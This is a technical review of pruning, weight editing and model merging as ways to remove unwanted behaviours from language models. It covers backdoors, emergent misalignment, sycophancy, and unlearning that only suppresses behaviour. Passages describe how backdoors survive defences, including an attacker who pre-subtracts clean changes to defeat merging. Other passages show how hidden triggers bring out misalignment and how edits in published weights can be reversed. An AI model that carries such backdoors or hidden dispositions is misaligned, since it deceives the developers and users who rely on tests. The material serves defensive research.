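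Perpendicular changes can still interact. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) examines merging an adapter from pretraining with one from supervised fine-tuning. Their weight changes were mostly far from parallel, yet merging them brought back traces of reasoning in the model's answers. The researchers then removed the part of the fine-tuning adapter that lay along the difference between the two adapters. This could reduce the traces or improve accuracy more than removing a random direction did. Some checks used only 40 examples, but the comparison with a random direction indicates that the choice of direction mattered. Adapters can also conflict in how they change a model's internal states. In *LoRA on the Go* (2025), about 16% of the adapter pairs selected for combined use pushed these states in partly opposite directions.

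An adapter's name or training purpose may also not reflect its effect. When Aharon and colleagues searched for the best coefficient for each of their adapters, the mathematics adapter worked best at −0.5, meaning that the model did better with half of that adapter subtracted than with any positive amount added. A developer therefore can't tell from the description alone whether to add or subtract an adapter.

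Emergent misalignment is a harder test because the unwanted behaviour extends far beyond the training examples. Arturi and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, compared the weight changes produced by fine-tuning on different narrow sets of harmful examples. The changes pointed in relatively similar directions, and models with weights partway between those of two fine-tuned models remained coherent and broadly misaligned. If different sets produce similar changes, subtracting the task vector from one set might help repair a model trained on another. But the intermediate models were all made from misaligned ones, so they do not test whether subtraction restores good behaviour. The shared direction could also include ordinary effects of fine-tuning, such as a new style of reply. Testing subtraction would require taking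 the task vector for one subject, such as bad medical advice, subtracting it from a model trained on another, such as risky financial advice, and comparing the result with that of subtracting a random change of equal size.

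## How the three compare by kind of unwanted behaviour

Pruning, editing and merging require different starting material, so which of them a developer can use often depends on what the developer has. All three require access to the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use any of them.

### What a developer has to supply

Pruning requires examples of the unwanted behaviour and of the behaviour to keep. A few dozen can be enough, but to collect them the developer must be able to make the model show the unwanted behaviour.

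Editing a fact takes very little data but requires a precise target, including the new answer. Methods that weaken a direction in the model's internal states, such as PISCES, don't require a new answer, but they do need a way to find the direction, such as words associated with a concept or a comparison between two sets of replies.

Merging needs a weight change trained on a model with the same architecture and, in practice, the same original weights, because a change learned from one starting point may have a different effect at another. Training the change can take little data and time. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a clean adapter for merging on a tenth of the usual training data. Their whole procedure took 20 to 35 minutes of training, compared with more than 150 for ordinary fine-tuning.

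### What a developer can adjust or undo

A developer who stores the weight change Δ can undo any of the three interventions by subtracting it. For pruning, Δ is a list of positions and old values. Without that list or a copy of the original model, the old values are lost.

Merging is the easiest to adjust because the developer can choose a new scaling factor λ and merge again without further training. Pruning gives coarser control when the developer adjusts how many weights to zero, but shrinking the weights instead allows finer adjustment.

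Edits are harder to withdraw one at a time. MEMIT writes a batch of facts as a single Δ. Even when each fact has its own change, later edits depend on earlier ones. If a developer makes the edit Δ₁ and then Δ₂, Δ₂ is calculated with Δ₁ in place. Subtracting Δ₁ afterwards shifts the output for the second fact's key k₂ by −Δ₁k₂, which can spoil the second edit.

### Editing methods against unlearning methods

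Unlearning means removing selected knowledge from a model while keeping the rest, usually by further training. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated unlearning as an edit that replaces the model's answer with a refusal such as "I don't know". They compared five editing methods with four training methods on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

In one test, the models had to forget 40 real-world facts from pretraining. In the other, they had to forget 20 answers about invented contracts, which the researchers had first taught them by fine-tuning. The score, ROUGE-1, measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Before unlearning, the score was 0.82 for Llama-2 and 0.86 for Mistral on the facts, and 1.00 for both on the contracts. Each cell below gives the score on the knowledge to forget, which should be low, followed by the score on the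 knowledge to keep, which should be high.

| Method | Facts, Llama-2 | Facts, Mistral | Contracts, Llama-2 | Contracts, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference (training) | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| DPO (training) | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| ROME (editing) | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
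| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

Gradient difference trains the model to make unwanted answers less likely while preserving its performance on other examples. WISE keeps its edits in a separate set of weights called a side memory.

Li and colleagues conclude that WISE and AlphaEdit are strong unlearning methods, especially for knowledge from pretraining. They combine the forget and keep scores as 1 − forget + keep, which gives 2 for perfect unlearning and about 1 for a model that has forgotten everything or nothing. On the facts in Llama-2, AlphaEdit scores 1.61, WISE 1.48 and gradient difference 1.32, which supports the conclusion. But on the same facts in Mistral, gradient difference scores 1.52, AlphaEdit 1.40 and WISE 1.08. The researchers point out that gradient difference has an advantage here because it trains on examples of what to keep.

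On the contracts, the best training method beat both editing methods in each model, and AlphaEdit destroyed most of the knowledge it should have kept. The researchers suggest that models may store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently. Another possible explanation is that AlphaEdit protects a sample of Wikipedia facts, which the invented contracts may not resemble.

Among the methods that left Llama-2 usable, AlphaEdit worked best on rephrased questions. Rephrasing raised its score on the facts to forget only from 0.08 to 0.14, compared with 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE. But its answers were often strange. Asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the edited model replied "204 years ago". The refusals were more relevant when the model wrote a suitable one for each question before the edit. Even so, when 20 people rated how trustworthy the answers were, the best method, WISE, averaged only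 about 3 out of 5.

Making the edits one after another with ROME ruined both models. Li and colleagues largely solved this by joining the questions in groups of five and giving each group one refusal, which reduced 80 edits to 16. ROME's combined score on Llama-2 was then 1.62, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64. Grouping works because many forgotten facts can share a refusal, whereas corrected facts each need their own answer.

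### All three against backdoors

Chen and colleagues tested all three interventions on backdoors. They merged each backdoored model with the clean one they had trained, and compared this with existing methods: ROME for editing, Wanda for pruning, and fine-pruning, which combines pruning with retraining. The table averages the results of five attacks on Llama-2-7B trained to classify film reviews. It shows the composite attack separately, which works only when the prompt contains several trigger words in different places.

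| Defence | Attack success, average | Attack success, composite attack | Accuracy on normal reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 100% | 77.7% |
| Editing (ROME) | 73.1% | 97.6% | 83.4% |
| Pruning (Wanda) | 64.4% | 95.9% | 83.1% |
| Fine-pruning | 41.6% | 33.2% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 22.6% | 100% | 91.0% |
| Merging with a clean model | 5.9% | 8.9% | 85.0% |

Merging did best by a wide margin, but its lead over fine-tuning came entirely from the composite attack. Fine-tuning held the other four attacks to success rates of 0 to 5.2%. In one chat test on DeepSeek-R1 (7B), Wanda cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 30%, but it also cut the model's score on normal conversations from 74% to 14%.

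The comparison favours merging because the researchers adapted it to backdoors themselves, while Wanda (pruning) and ROME (editing) were designed for other purposes. The results are therefore good evidence that merging works on these backdoors, but weak evidence that pruning and editing cannot.

An edit designed for backdoors does much better. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compare a model's average internal states when it replies to prompts with and without the trigger. Their method, NEEDLE, removes the difference, called the "backdoor direction", from the output matrices of the middle and later layers. Across six backdoors, it lowered average attack success from over 99% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. Scores on general tests fell by less than 1%. Fine-tuning on prompts that contained the trigger, paired with normal replies, left average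 attack success at about 29% in both models. NEEDLE's main limitation is that the developer must already know the trigger.

### The order of interventions

A developer may need several interventions on one model, and a later one can undo an earlier one. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied pairs of methods to Llama-3-8B in both orders. They used MEMIT, fine-tuning and LoRA to edit facts, three training methods to unlearn hazardous knowledge, and pruning or lower-precision storage to compress the model.

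They measure the outcome in two ways. Order-free error is how far the better of the two orders falls short of a perfect score, and order sensitivity is the difference between the two orders' scores. For example, MEMIT combined with Wanda had an order-free error of 0.05 and an order sensitivity of 0.24, so the edits succeeded 95% of the time in one order and 71% in the other. When a method has an adjustable strength, they can also plot a curve of each order's scores over a range of settings. Order-free error is then the area above the better curve, and order sensitivity is the area between the two curves.

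Edits generally survived better when pruning came first, while unlearning often worked better when pruning came afterwards, although this varied with the method. For a developer who needs all three, these results suggest unlearning first, then pruning, then editing.

The order of the two steps mattered most when editing was combined with unlearning. With LoRA edits and gradient-ascent unlearning, edit success was 100% in one order and zero in the other. When RMU was the unlearning method, the order changed edit success by at most one percentage point. Scores on the MMLU exam often did not reflect such differences. When MEMIT editing was combined with Wanda pruning, the MMLU scores were the same in both orders.

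The pruning in these figures set 25% of the weights to zero to save memory, at least 25,000 times the share that Orgad and colleagues removed to stop harmful answers. The study is therefore weak evidence of how targeted pruning would affect an edit. It does show that developers need to check again for a removed behaviour after compressing the model.

### Results by kind of behaviour

The table shows what each intervention has achieved, with model sizes in billions of weights (B) where available. A dash means that none of the studies discussed so far tested that combination, though others may have.

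| Behaviour | Pruning | Editing | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and concepts | Removing trivia knowledge also removed the ability to give harmful answers (Orgad and colleagues) | Refusals replaced 40 facts (Li and colleagues, 7B); concepts became much harder to elicit (Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 2B and 8B) | – |
| Harmful compliance | Large reductions (Si and colleagues, 7B; Orgad and colleagues, 8B to 32B) | An edit based on one example made answers safer (DINM) | Adding an alignment vector made specialised models safer (Thakkar et al.) |
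| Toxic style | – | Lower toxicity (Model Surgery, 7B) | Lower toxicity (Ilharco and colleagues, GPT-2 Large; Damirchi and colleagues, 7B) |
| Backdoors | General-purpose pruning left 64% attack success (Chen and colleagues, 7B) | With a known trigger, 2 to 5% attack success remained (Kim and colleagues, 4B) | Without the trigger, 6% attack success remained (Chen and colleagues, 7B) |
| Sycophancy | Less yielding to users, but also to reliable sources (Shapira and colleagues, 7B and 8B) | – | Weight steering could strengthen or weaken it (Fierro and Roger) |
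| Emergent misalignment | Less spread when pruning came before the harmful training (Orgad and colleagues) | Three weight edits left it in place (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*) | – |

The percentages come from different attacks and models, so they cannot be used to rank the interventions. No model with a stated size has more than 32 billion weights. The gaps may also reflect what researchers chose to test. For instance, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* lists restricted knowledge among the things that subtracting a task vector can weaken.

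### A backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Without the trigger, B-TAP and NEEDLE have no examples to work from. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by removing the attention heads that contribute least to normal performance, while checking accuracy to avoid pruning too much. Of the six ways it tests to choose heads, gradient-based pruning worked best against triggers based on sentence structure. Methods based on reinforcement learning and on uncertainty worked better against triggers based on writing style.

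Pruning the attention heads that a model needs least removes a backdoor only if the backdoor uses those heads, which is not always the case. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on a backdoor that switches a model's output to another language. The heads that respond to its trigger are largely the same ones that normally determine the output language, so pruning the least useful heads would leave the backdoor in place.

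Merging has the advantage here because averaging does not require knowing the trigger. But an attacker who expects this defence can prepare for it by subtracting a clean model's changes from the backdoored model in advance. Chen and colleagues tried this with the composite attack on Llama-2, using an emotion-recognition task. Against their full defence, which also adds keyword definitions to each prompt, the prepared attack succeeded 15.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the unprepared attack. Merging also requires a clean base model. If the backdoor entered during pretraining, an adapter trained on the same base model would not remove it, so averaging the two models would preserve it.

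PROTOPURIFY, the method in *Plato's Form* (2026), compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to find weight changes typical of known backdoors. It then weakens only the matching part of a suspect model's weight changes, by an amount the developer can adjust. An unknown backdoor would presumably have to resemble the known ones for this to work.

Further training can also disable backdoors the developer doesn't know about. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in the same model and trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, training against the trigger for German text, or against either trigger that changed capitalisation, also suppressed the backdoor that switched to French. Training on ordinary text alone did not. A developer could therefore plant harmless backdoors and then remove them in the hope of disabling an attacker's. But backdoors that produced a fixed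 sentence survived almost all training against other kinds of backdoor. An attacker who wants a model to insert one particular line of code might use a backdoor of this type.

### A behaviour that shares weights with a useful skill

NEEDLE also had to address an overlap between the backdoor direction and the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test on Gemma, removing only the backdoor direction cut attack success to 5.5% but raised the share of harmful responses by 14.0 percentage points.

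A small example shows how Kim and colleagues reduce this damage. Suppose a matrix outputs the vector (1, 2), the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8). The backdoor part of the output is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 times the backdoor direction gives (−0.32, 0.24), which removes the backdoor part but also lowers the refusal part from 1 to −0.32. NEEDLE changes the output only at right angles to the refusal direction, which here means changing only the second number. This gives (1, −0.75), whose backdoor part is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0 and whose refusal part is still 1.

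For a whole matrix, the edit is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

Here b is the backdoor direction, the columns of R are the refusal directions, and u is the part of b outside them. The more b overlaps with the refusal directions, the smaller u is and the larger the change has to be. In the example, the second number falls by 2.75, whereas the simple edit moves the output by a distance of 2.2. If b lay entirely within the refusal directions, u would be zero and no such edit would exist.

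Protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful responses only from 14.0 to 11.6 points. Protecting four directions and correcting for how each edited layer affects the next reduced it to 5.8. The hardest backdoors to remove made the model refuse harmless requests, because the unwanted behaviour was itself a refusal. One still worked 15.5% of the time in Qwen after the edit. Fine-tuning with the known trigger cut this to 0.5%, but raised harmful responses by 17.5 points, compared with 1.7 for NEEDLE.

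Pruning is less flexible because it can only keep or zero a weight that serves both the unwanted behaviour and a useful skill. Subtracting a task vector weakens both unless the developer first separates them, as Damirchi and colleagues try to do. Developers can protect only the skills they think to include, as with pruning against sycophancy. Kim and colleagues could protect refusal because they had measured harmful responses.

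### A disposition with no fixed output

Li and colleagues' method for facts, which replaces answers with refusals, would not be an acceptable repair for a disposition such as giving bad advice on every subject. A model that refused every medical question would stop giving good medical advice as well as bad.

An edit along a direction doesn't need a replacement answer, but the direction is harder to find for a disposition than for a backdoor. For a backdoor, Kim and colleagues can compare the model's internal states on the same prompt with and without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for most of the difference. For a disposition, a developer would have to compare good and bad replies, or the model before and after harmful training. These comparisons also pick up differences in tone, length and subject. Choosing examples for pruning is difficult for the same reason.

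In principle, merging fits this case best because it needs only varied examples, and contrastive weight steering also cancels some of the irrelevant differences. Its results on sycophancy are encouraging. However, sycophancy is easier to define than emergent misalignment, because a test can check whether the model gives up a correct answer under pressure. For emergent misalignment, the clearest success came from pruning before the harmful training, which does not help a developer whose model is already misaligned.

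## Whether the behaviour is removed or only suppressed

A model that stops misbehaving in tests after a weight intervention may have lost the behaviour, kept it for untested prompts, or lost only one step of the process that produces it. Thirty harmful examples restored much of what Orgad and colleagues had pruned from their models, and retraining restored much of the knowledge that PISCES had erased. Researchers therefore try to bring a behaviour back before they call it removed.

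### A standard for removal

An intervention has removed a behaviour if the behaviour returns no more easily than it would arise in a model that never had it. If the behaviour is rare on ordinary prompts but returns more easily than it would arise in such a model, the intervention has only suppressed it.

One way to measure how easily a model learns the behaviour is to count the training examples needed to make half of its answers bad. Suppose a model that never had the behaviour needs 500. If the treated model also needs 500, the intervention passes this test. If it needs only 30, the behaviour was suppressed. If it needs 300, the intervention removed only part of what made the behaviour easy to produce.

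The comparison is necessary because training can teach a capable model almost any behaviour, including one it never had. If fine-tuning caused the behaviour, the model from before fine-tuning can serve as the reference. If the behaviour comes from pretraining, a developer would have to train a second model without the relevant data to get a reference, which is usually too expensive for a large language model.

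*UNO* (2025) makes this comparison with image generators, which take less compute to retrain. The researchers gave each model 20 examples of the forgotten images and 50 training updates. All the treated models produced fewer forgotten images than the reference model on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. These are single runs, but they show that success on one dataset does not guarantee success on another.

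Researchers use three kinds of test, which need different access to the model and support different conclusions.

| Test | Access needed | If the behaviour returns | If it does not return |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts or triggers | Sending prompts | The behaviour was suppressed | Another prompt may still bring it back |
| Brief retraining | The weights or a fine-tuning service | The behaviour was suppressed, provided that the reference model learns it more slowly | The behaviour may be gone, or the model may be too damaged to learn |
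| Adding an internal direction back | The weights and a known direction | The rest of the model still responds to that direction | The behaviour may depend on a different direction |

### New prompts and triggers

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. One recipe in five was for a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment. But when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, matched that of the original model, so this test did not detect the misalignment either.

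The researchers also trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. A system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from under 2.1% to 43.3%.

Further training can reverse most of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to almost zero on the standard questions and to 0.41% with the Python prompt. The original model's rate with that prompt was zero, so a small part of the behaviour survived.

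A tester may not be able to guess the trigger. In another experiment, the system prompt during training described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Such a prompt is meant to explain the bad examples so that the model does not generalise from them. The trained models behaved much better without a system prompt, but a prompt telling them to be direct and honest could bring out the misalignment. The same prompts did not do this to the original model.

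Dubiński and colleagues studied training methods, not weight interventions. But a low rate of misbehaviour on ordinary prompts is equally weak evidence that pruning, editing or merging has removed a behaviour, because it covers only those prompts. Even for those prompts, the measured rate is not very precise. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time on a prompt will still give 100 good answers in a row about once in 20 attempts. Developers who know which data caused a behaviour can write test prompts that resemble it, but they have no such guide when the behaviour comes from pretraining.

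### Brief retraining

A model can retain material that was meant to be removed even when prompts recover almost none of it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's score on the targeted material from 78.90 to 0.00. Adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, five worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision recovered at most 0.03 points, but retraining restored the score to 78.21.

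Such a recovery is hard to interpret if the retraining data contain the tested answers, since the model may have learned them again. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) avoids this problem, as the PISCES tests did. It applied five unlearning methods, retrained each model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten examples, and tested it on the rest. Much of the knowledge from the examples left out of retraining returned. Even retraining on harmless data restored some of it in most of the models.

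A broken model can also be mistaken for a successful removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes retraining tests on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions seemed to resist retraining only because the model had collapsed. The researchers could identify these because the way they processed general material had changed, as well as the way they processed the forgotten subject.

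*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) applies the test to weight edits. The researchers edited a small model to hide a memorised secret, then trained it on the secret until it gave the secret a probability above 90%. This took one step after an edit to a value matrix and three steps after an edit to the MLP. The unedited model needed two steps, so the edits gave almost no protection. Throughout, a classifier that read the model's internal states could still detect the secret. After 50 steps of training on unrelated material, however, the edited model still gave the secret a probability below 0.3%, no higher than a randomly initialised model did. The edit therefore protected against accidental recovery, but not against someone who trained the model on the secret.

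*BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method that makes a low-rank change to a model's weights. In one test on a model with three billion weights, it scored best of eight methods, but one pass of training on the forgotten data weakened its effect. The result may not carry over to merged models, because BLADE optimises its weight change for forgetting, whereas task-vector negation subtracts a change that was trained to produce the unwanted behaviour.

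In an older pruning experiment, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied where in a model a lost ability reappears. They trained DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, to recognise names in text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words, and zeroed the top half. The model's F1 score, which counts both missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes of retraining raised it to 0.915.

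After pruning, the concept of place names had moved to earlier layers. The neurons that now represented it had often responded to related concepts before, and they now responded to a mixture of old and new ones. A developer who inspected only the pruned neurons could therefore miss that the concept had returned.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the concept survived the pruning. Lo and colleagues retrained the model on the naming task itself, which it had originally learned in only three passes, so it may have learned the task again from scratch. As a control, they also pruned random neurons in another small model, DistilGPT2. This did more damage than pruning the same number of place-name neurons, and the model recovered more slowly, although it regained its full score after eight passes. Recovery may have been faster after targeted pruning only because more of the model was left intact.

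### Adding the direction back

Researchers can also test an intervention without training the model if they know an internal direction that produces the behaviour. They add the direction to the residual stream at increasing strengths and record the strength at which the behaviour appears.

In the two-by-two example, the input k = (1, 1) gave the output (2, 4), and the second number was the unwanted behaviour. Clearing the direction (0, 1) from the matrix means zeroing row 2, so the output becomes (2, 0). Adding (0, 4) to that output restores (2, 4), so every later layer receives what it received before the edit. The test therefore shows whether the rest of the model still responds to the direction, but not whether the edited model would produce it on its own.

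*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, by Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, applies this test to emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions, Nadaf had the model read the same text under two system prompts, one describing the writer as giving reckless and harmful guidance and the other as careful and helpful. Because the text was identical, the difference between the model's internal states mainly reflected what it had been told about the writer. Texts about medicine, finance, sports and code gave similar directions, and the model had them before any harmful fine-tuning.

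Nadaf measured the effect of weight edits with a margin, the log-probability of a prepared misaligned answer minus that of a prepared aligned answer. A higher margin means the misaligned answer is relatively more likely. The edited models did not generate answers in these tests, so the results concern probabilities rather than observed behaviour.

### Three weight edits that failed

One edit was meant to remove the general disposition to give misaligned answers while keeping the ability to portray a bad character, such as a villain in a story. It lowered the margin for misaligned answers by 0.23 and the margin for portraying bad characters by 0.46. The difference between the two reductions was within the range of chance, so there was no sign that the edit was selective.

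Another edit removed the persona directions from the adapters of three misaligned models, which other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The full adapters had raised the margin by about 30, and removing the persona directions lowered it by at most 0.15. These directions made up about 0.3% of each adapter's weight change, so the edit left nearly all of the harmful training in place.

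The most informative edit removed the persona directions from six matrices that write to the residual stream, two in each of three layers. Nadaf then added the strongest direction back at doses from 0 to 0.30. In both the edited and unedited models, the margin first rose by more than 4 at a dose of 0.15. Across the whole range, it rose about 21% more steeply in the edited model. Adding a random direction never raised the margin by more than 4. The doses were 0.075 apart, so the test could have missed a small difference between the models in the dose needed to pass that threshold.

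Nadaf also searched the edited model again for the persona directions. About 97% of what the search found lay within the directions that the edit had cleared. No training took place between the edit and the search, so the changes to the weights were still in place, although the paper describes the direction as having re-formed. The edit changed six of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream (two in each of the model's 48 layers), and the other 90 could still write along the cleared directions.

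Only the adapter edit changed models that were misaligned, although the paper presents all three edits as repairs after training. The other two changed the original model, which had never received harmful fine-tuning, so the test with added doses cannot show that an acquired disposition survived an edit. Nadaf expects a true removal to raise the dose needed, which would make the edited model more resistant than one that was never misaligned. This is stricter than the definition of removal given above, under which an edited model would pass if it needed the same dose as the original. The result does show that clearing the directions from a few matrices does not protect against someone who can add them back.

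Nadaf also tested the edited model with a trigger prompt. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the margin then passed the threshold, so the test doesn't show whether the behaviour was removed or only suppressed.

### Removing the direction during training

Removing the persona directions from the model's activations had a much larger effect. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the directions from the residual stream at every step. None of the model's 2,100 answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the intervention. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The protection held after a second pass through the training data and with a second harmful dataset.

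The intervention also stopped the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. On questions about the training subject, the share of answers that followed the bad advice fell from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf counts these answers with the same alignment score used for the unrelated questions, so anything that makes all answers safer lowers both figures. It is unclear whether the intervention removed a tendency towards misalignment or the capacity to represent a bad character at all. The difference matters to a developer who wants to keep a useful skill from the same training.

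Removing the directions was less effective once the model was misaligned. When Nadaf did this while the model was answering, misalignment fell by only 36% (margin of error 17 to 52%). By then the model may have had other ways to express the disposition, or this form of the intervention may have been weaker. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. The directions can therefore produce misalignment without harmful training, but they account for only part of the misalignment that training has established.

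Removing the same directions from the weight updates during training barely changed the rate, which was 26.6% with this restriction and 26.7% without it. Nadaf attributes this to harmful fine-tuning changing the weights along other directions, which have almost no overlap with the persona directions. Eight directions shared by the three misaligned models contained about 100 times as much of the weight change as expected by chance. Preventing a new fine-tune from changing the weights along these eight lowered the margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions. It also cut the margin for portraying bad characters from 9.31 to 3.50.

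Nadaf never edited these eight directions in a model that was already misaligned, although they seem the most promising target for a repair. The three failed edits therefore rule out only one way of choosing weight directions, in one 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA, and other weight edits might still work.

### Why pruning beforehand is no contradiction

In experiments by Orgad and colleagues, pruning before harmful fine-tuning made emergent misalignment less common. Their experiments included the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same three subjects. The table shows that result beside Nadaf's.

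| Intervention | Timing | What it changed | Broad misalignment | Narrow trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning (Orgad and colleagues) | Before harmful fine-tuning | Single weights with high B-TAP scores | Less frequent in written answers | Still learned |
| Removing persona directions (Nadaf) | During fine-tuning | Activations | 27.7% to 0.0% of written answers | Abolished |
| Removing persona directions (Nadaf) | After fine-tuning | The adapter's weight change | Margin fell by at most 0.15, after a rise of about 30 | Margin fell by 0.12 to 0.27 |
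| Removing persona directions (Nadaf) | While a misaligned model answers | Activations | 36% lower in written answers | Not reported |

The studies differ in the timing of the intervention, the method of choosing weights and the outcome measured, so the success of pruning doesn't contradict the failure of the later edits. The weights a model needs to become misaligned may not be the ones that keep it misaligned. Nadaf's edits could also have failed because they targeted the wrong directions, regardless of when they were made.

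The pruning result is more encouraging for prevention than Nadaf's, because it spared the narrow behaviour that Nadaf's intervention eliminated. To separate the effect of timing from that of the choice of weights, researchers could start with copies of one misaligned model. They could prune the weights that B-TAP selects in one copy, edit the eight shared directions in another, and compare both with matched random controls. Retraining each copy would then show whether any improvement lasts.

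### When suppression may be enough

Most people who use a commercial model can only send it prompts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes suppression as a defence that holds against these users under standard conditions, and calls true forgetting in large models an open problem. The Yi-6B result supports the survey's view of suppression, since no prompt recovered the forgotten material. Suppression may be enough in practice for a company that needs its model to stop reciting a book.

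The argument assumes that users cannot retrain the model, but keeping the weights private does not ensure this. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights. A provider that offers such a service has to consider that customers may weaken a suppression by retraining the model, either deliberately or by accident.

The developer's own later training can also undo edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested edited models in 254 configurations and found that unrelated fine-tuning usually undid some of the edits. In the worst LoRA case, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama-2 fell from 93.23% to 50.45%. MEMIT's edits generally lasted better. With 100 edits, the same kind of fine-tuning lowered MEMIT's success rate by 9.7 percentage points and AlphaEdit's by 35.4.

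Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because later training can freely change the little-used directions that hold them. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models lost edited facts more readily than facts they had learned in pretraining. A model that loses an edit may give a third answer instead of the old one, but a developer who used the edit to hide something can no longer rely on it.

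Suppression offers the least protection when a developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then retrain the model to restore the behaviour, and some attacks work without retraining. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a method that finds chosen edits in a model's weights and reverses them, singly or 50 at a time, in models with 100 edited facts. Anyone who restores the behaviour can also share the restored model.

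Whether suppression is enough also depends on the kind of behaviour. A developer can test for a hidden fact with a limited range of questions, but a disposition can appear on any subject and behind a trigger that looks harmless. Suppressing a fact may therefore be adequate for a private model with no fine-tuning service, if the developer repeats the prompt tests after every later round of training. The same tests are more likely to miss a disposition, because its trigger may be one that nobody has tried.

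## Whether finding a location shows where to edit

Engineers who prune or edit a model usually begin by looking for the place on which the unwanted behaviour depends. Three claims lead from that search to the edit:

1. The behaviour depends on a component, because disturbing the component changes the behaviour.
2. A component on which a behaviour depends also stores it.
3. The best place to change a behaviour is where the model stores it.

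An example with two weights shows how finding a location can fail to show where to edit. Suppose one layer computes h = 2x from an input x, and the next computes the answer y = 3h, so x = 1 gives 6. Setting either weight to zero makes the answer 0, so the answer depends on both. An engineer who wants an answer of 3 can halve either weight, and the zeroing test doesn't show which one to choose.

The choice of layer matters if another part of the model also uses h, for example to compute z = 5h. Halving the weight in the later layer leaves z at 10, while halving the weight in the earlier layer lowers it to 5. The engineer should edit the later layer if z supports a useful skill, and the earlier layer if z also leads to the unwanted answer.

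### Strong traces and successful edits

Meng and colleagues used causal traces averaged over many facts to help choose the layer that ROME edits. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests whether editing an individual fact works better at layers where that fact's own trace is strong.

The researchers used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact statements that it completed correctly. They edited each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and compared two fractions. The tracing effect is the share of the true answer's lost probability that returned when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers in the corrupted run. The rewrite score measures how far the edit raised the probability p of the new, false answer:

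rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

If an edit raises the false answer from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98 = 0.5.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

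Part of the reason is that ROME nearly always succeeds on this measure. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The scores on rephrased prompts are a better test, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variation. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, so tracing helped little there too.

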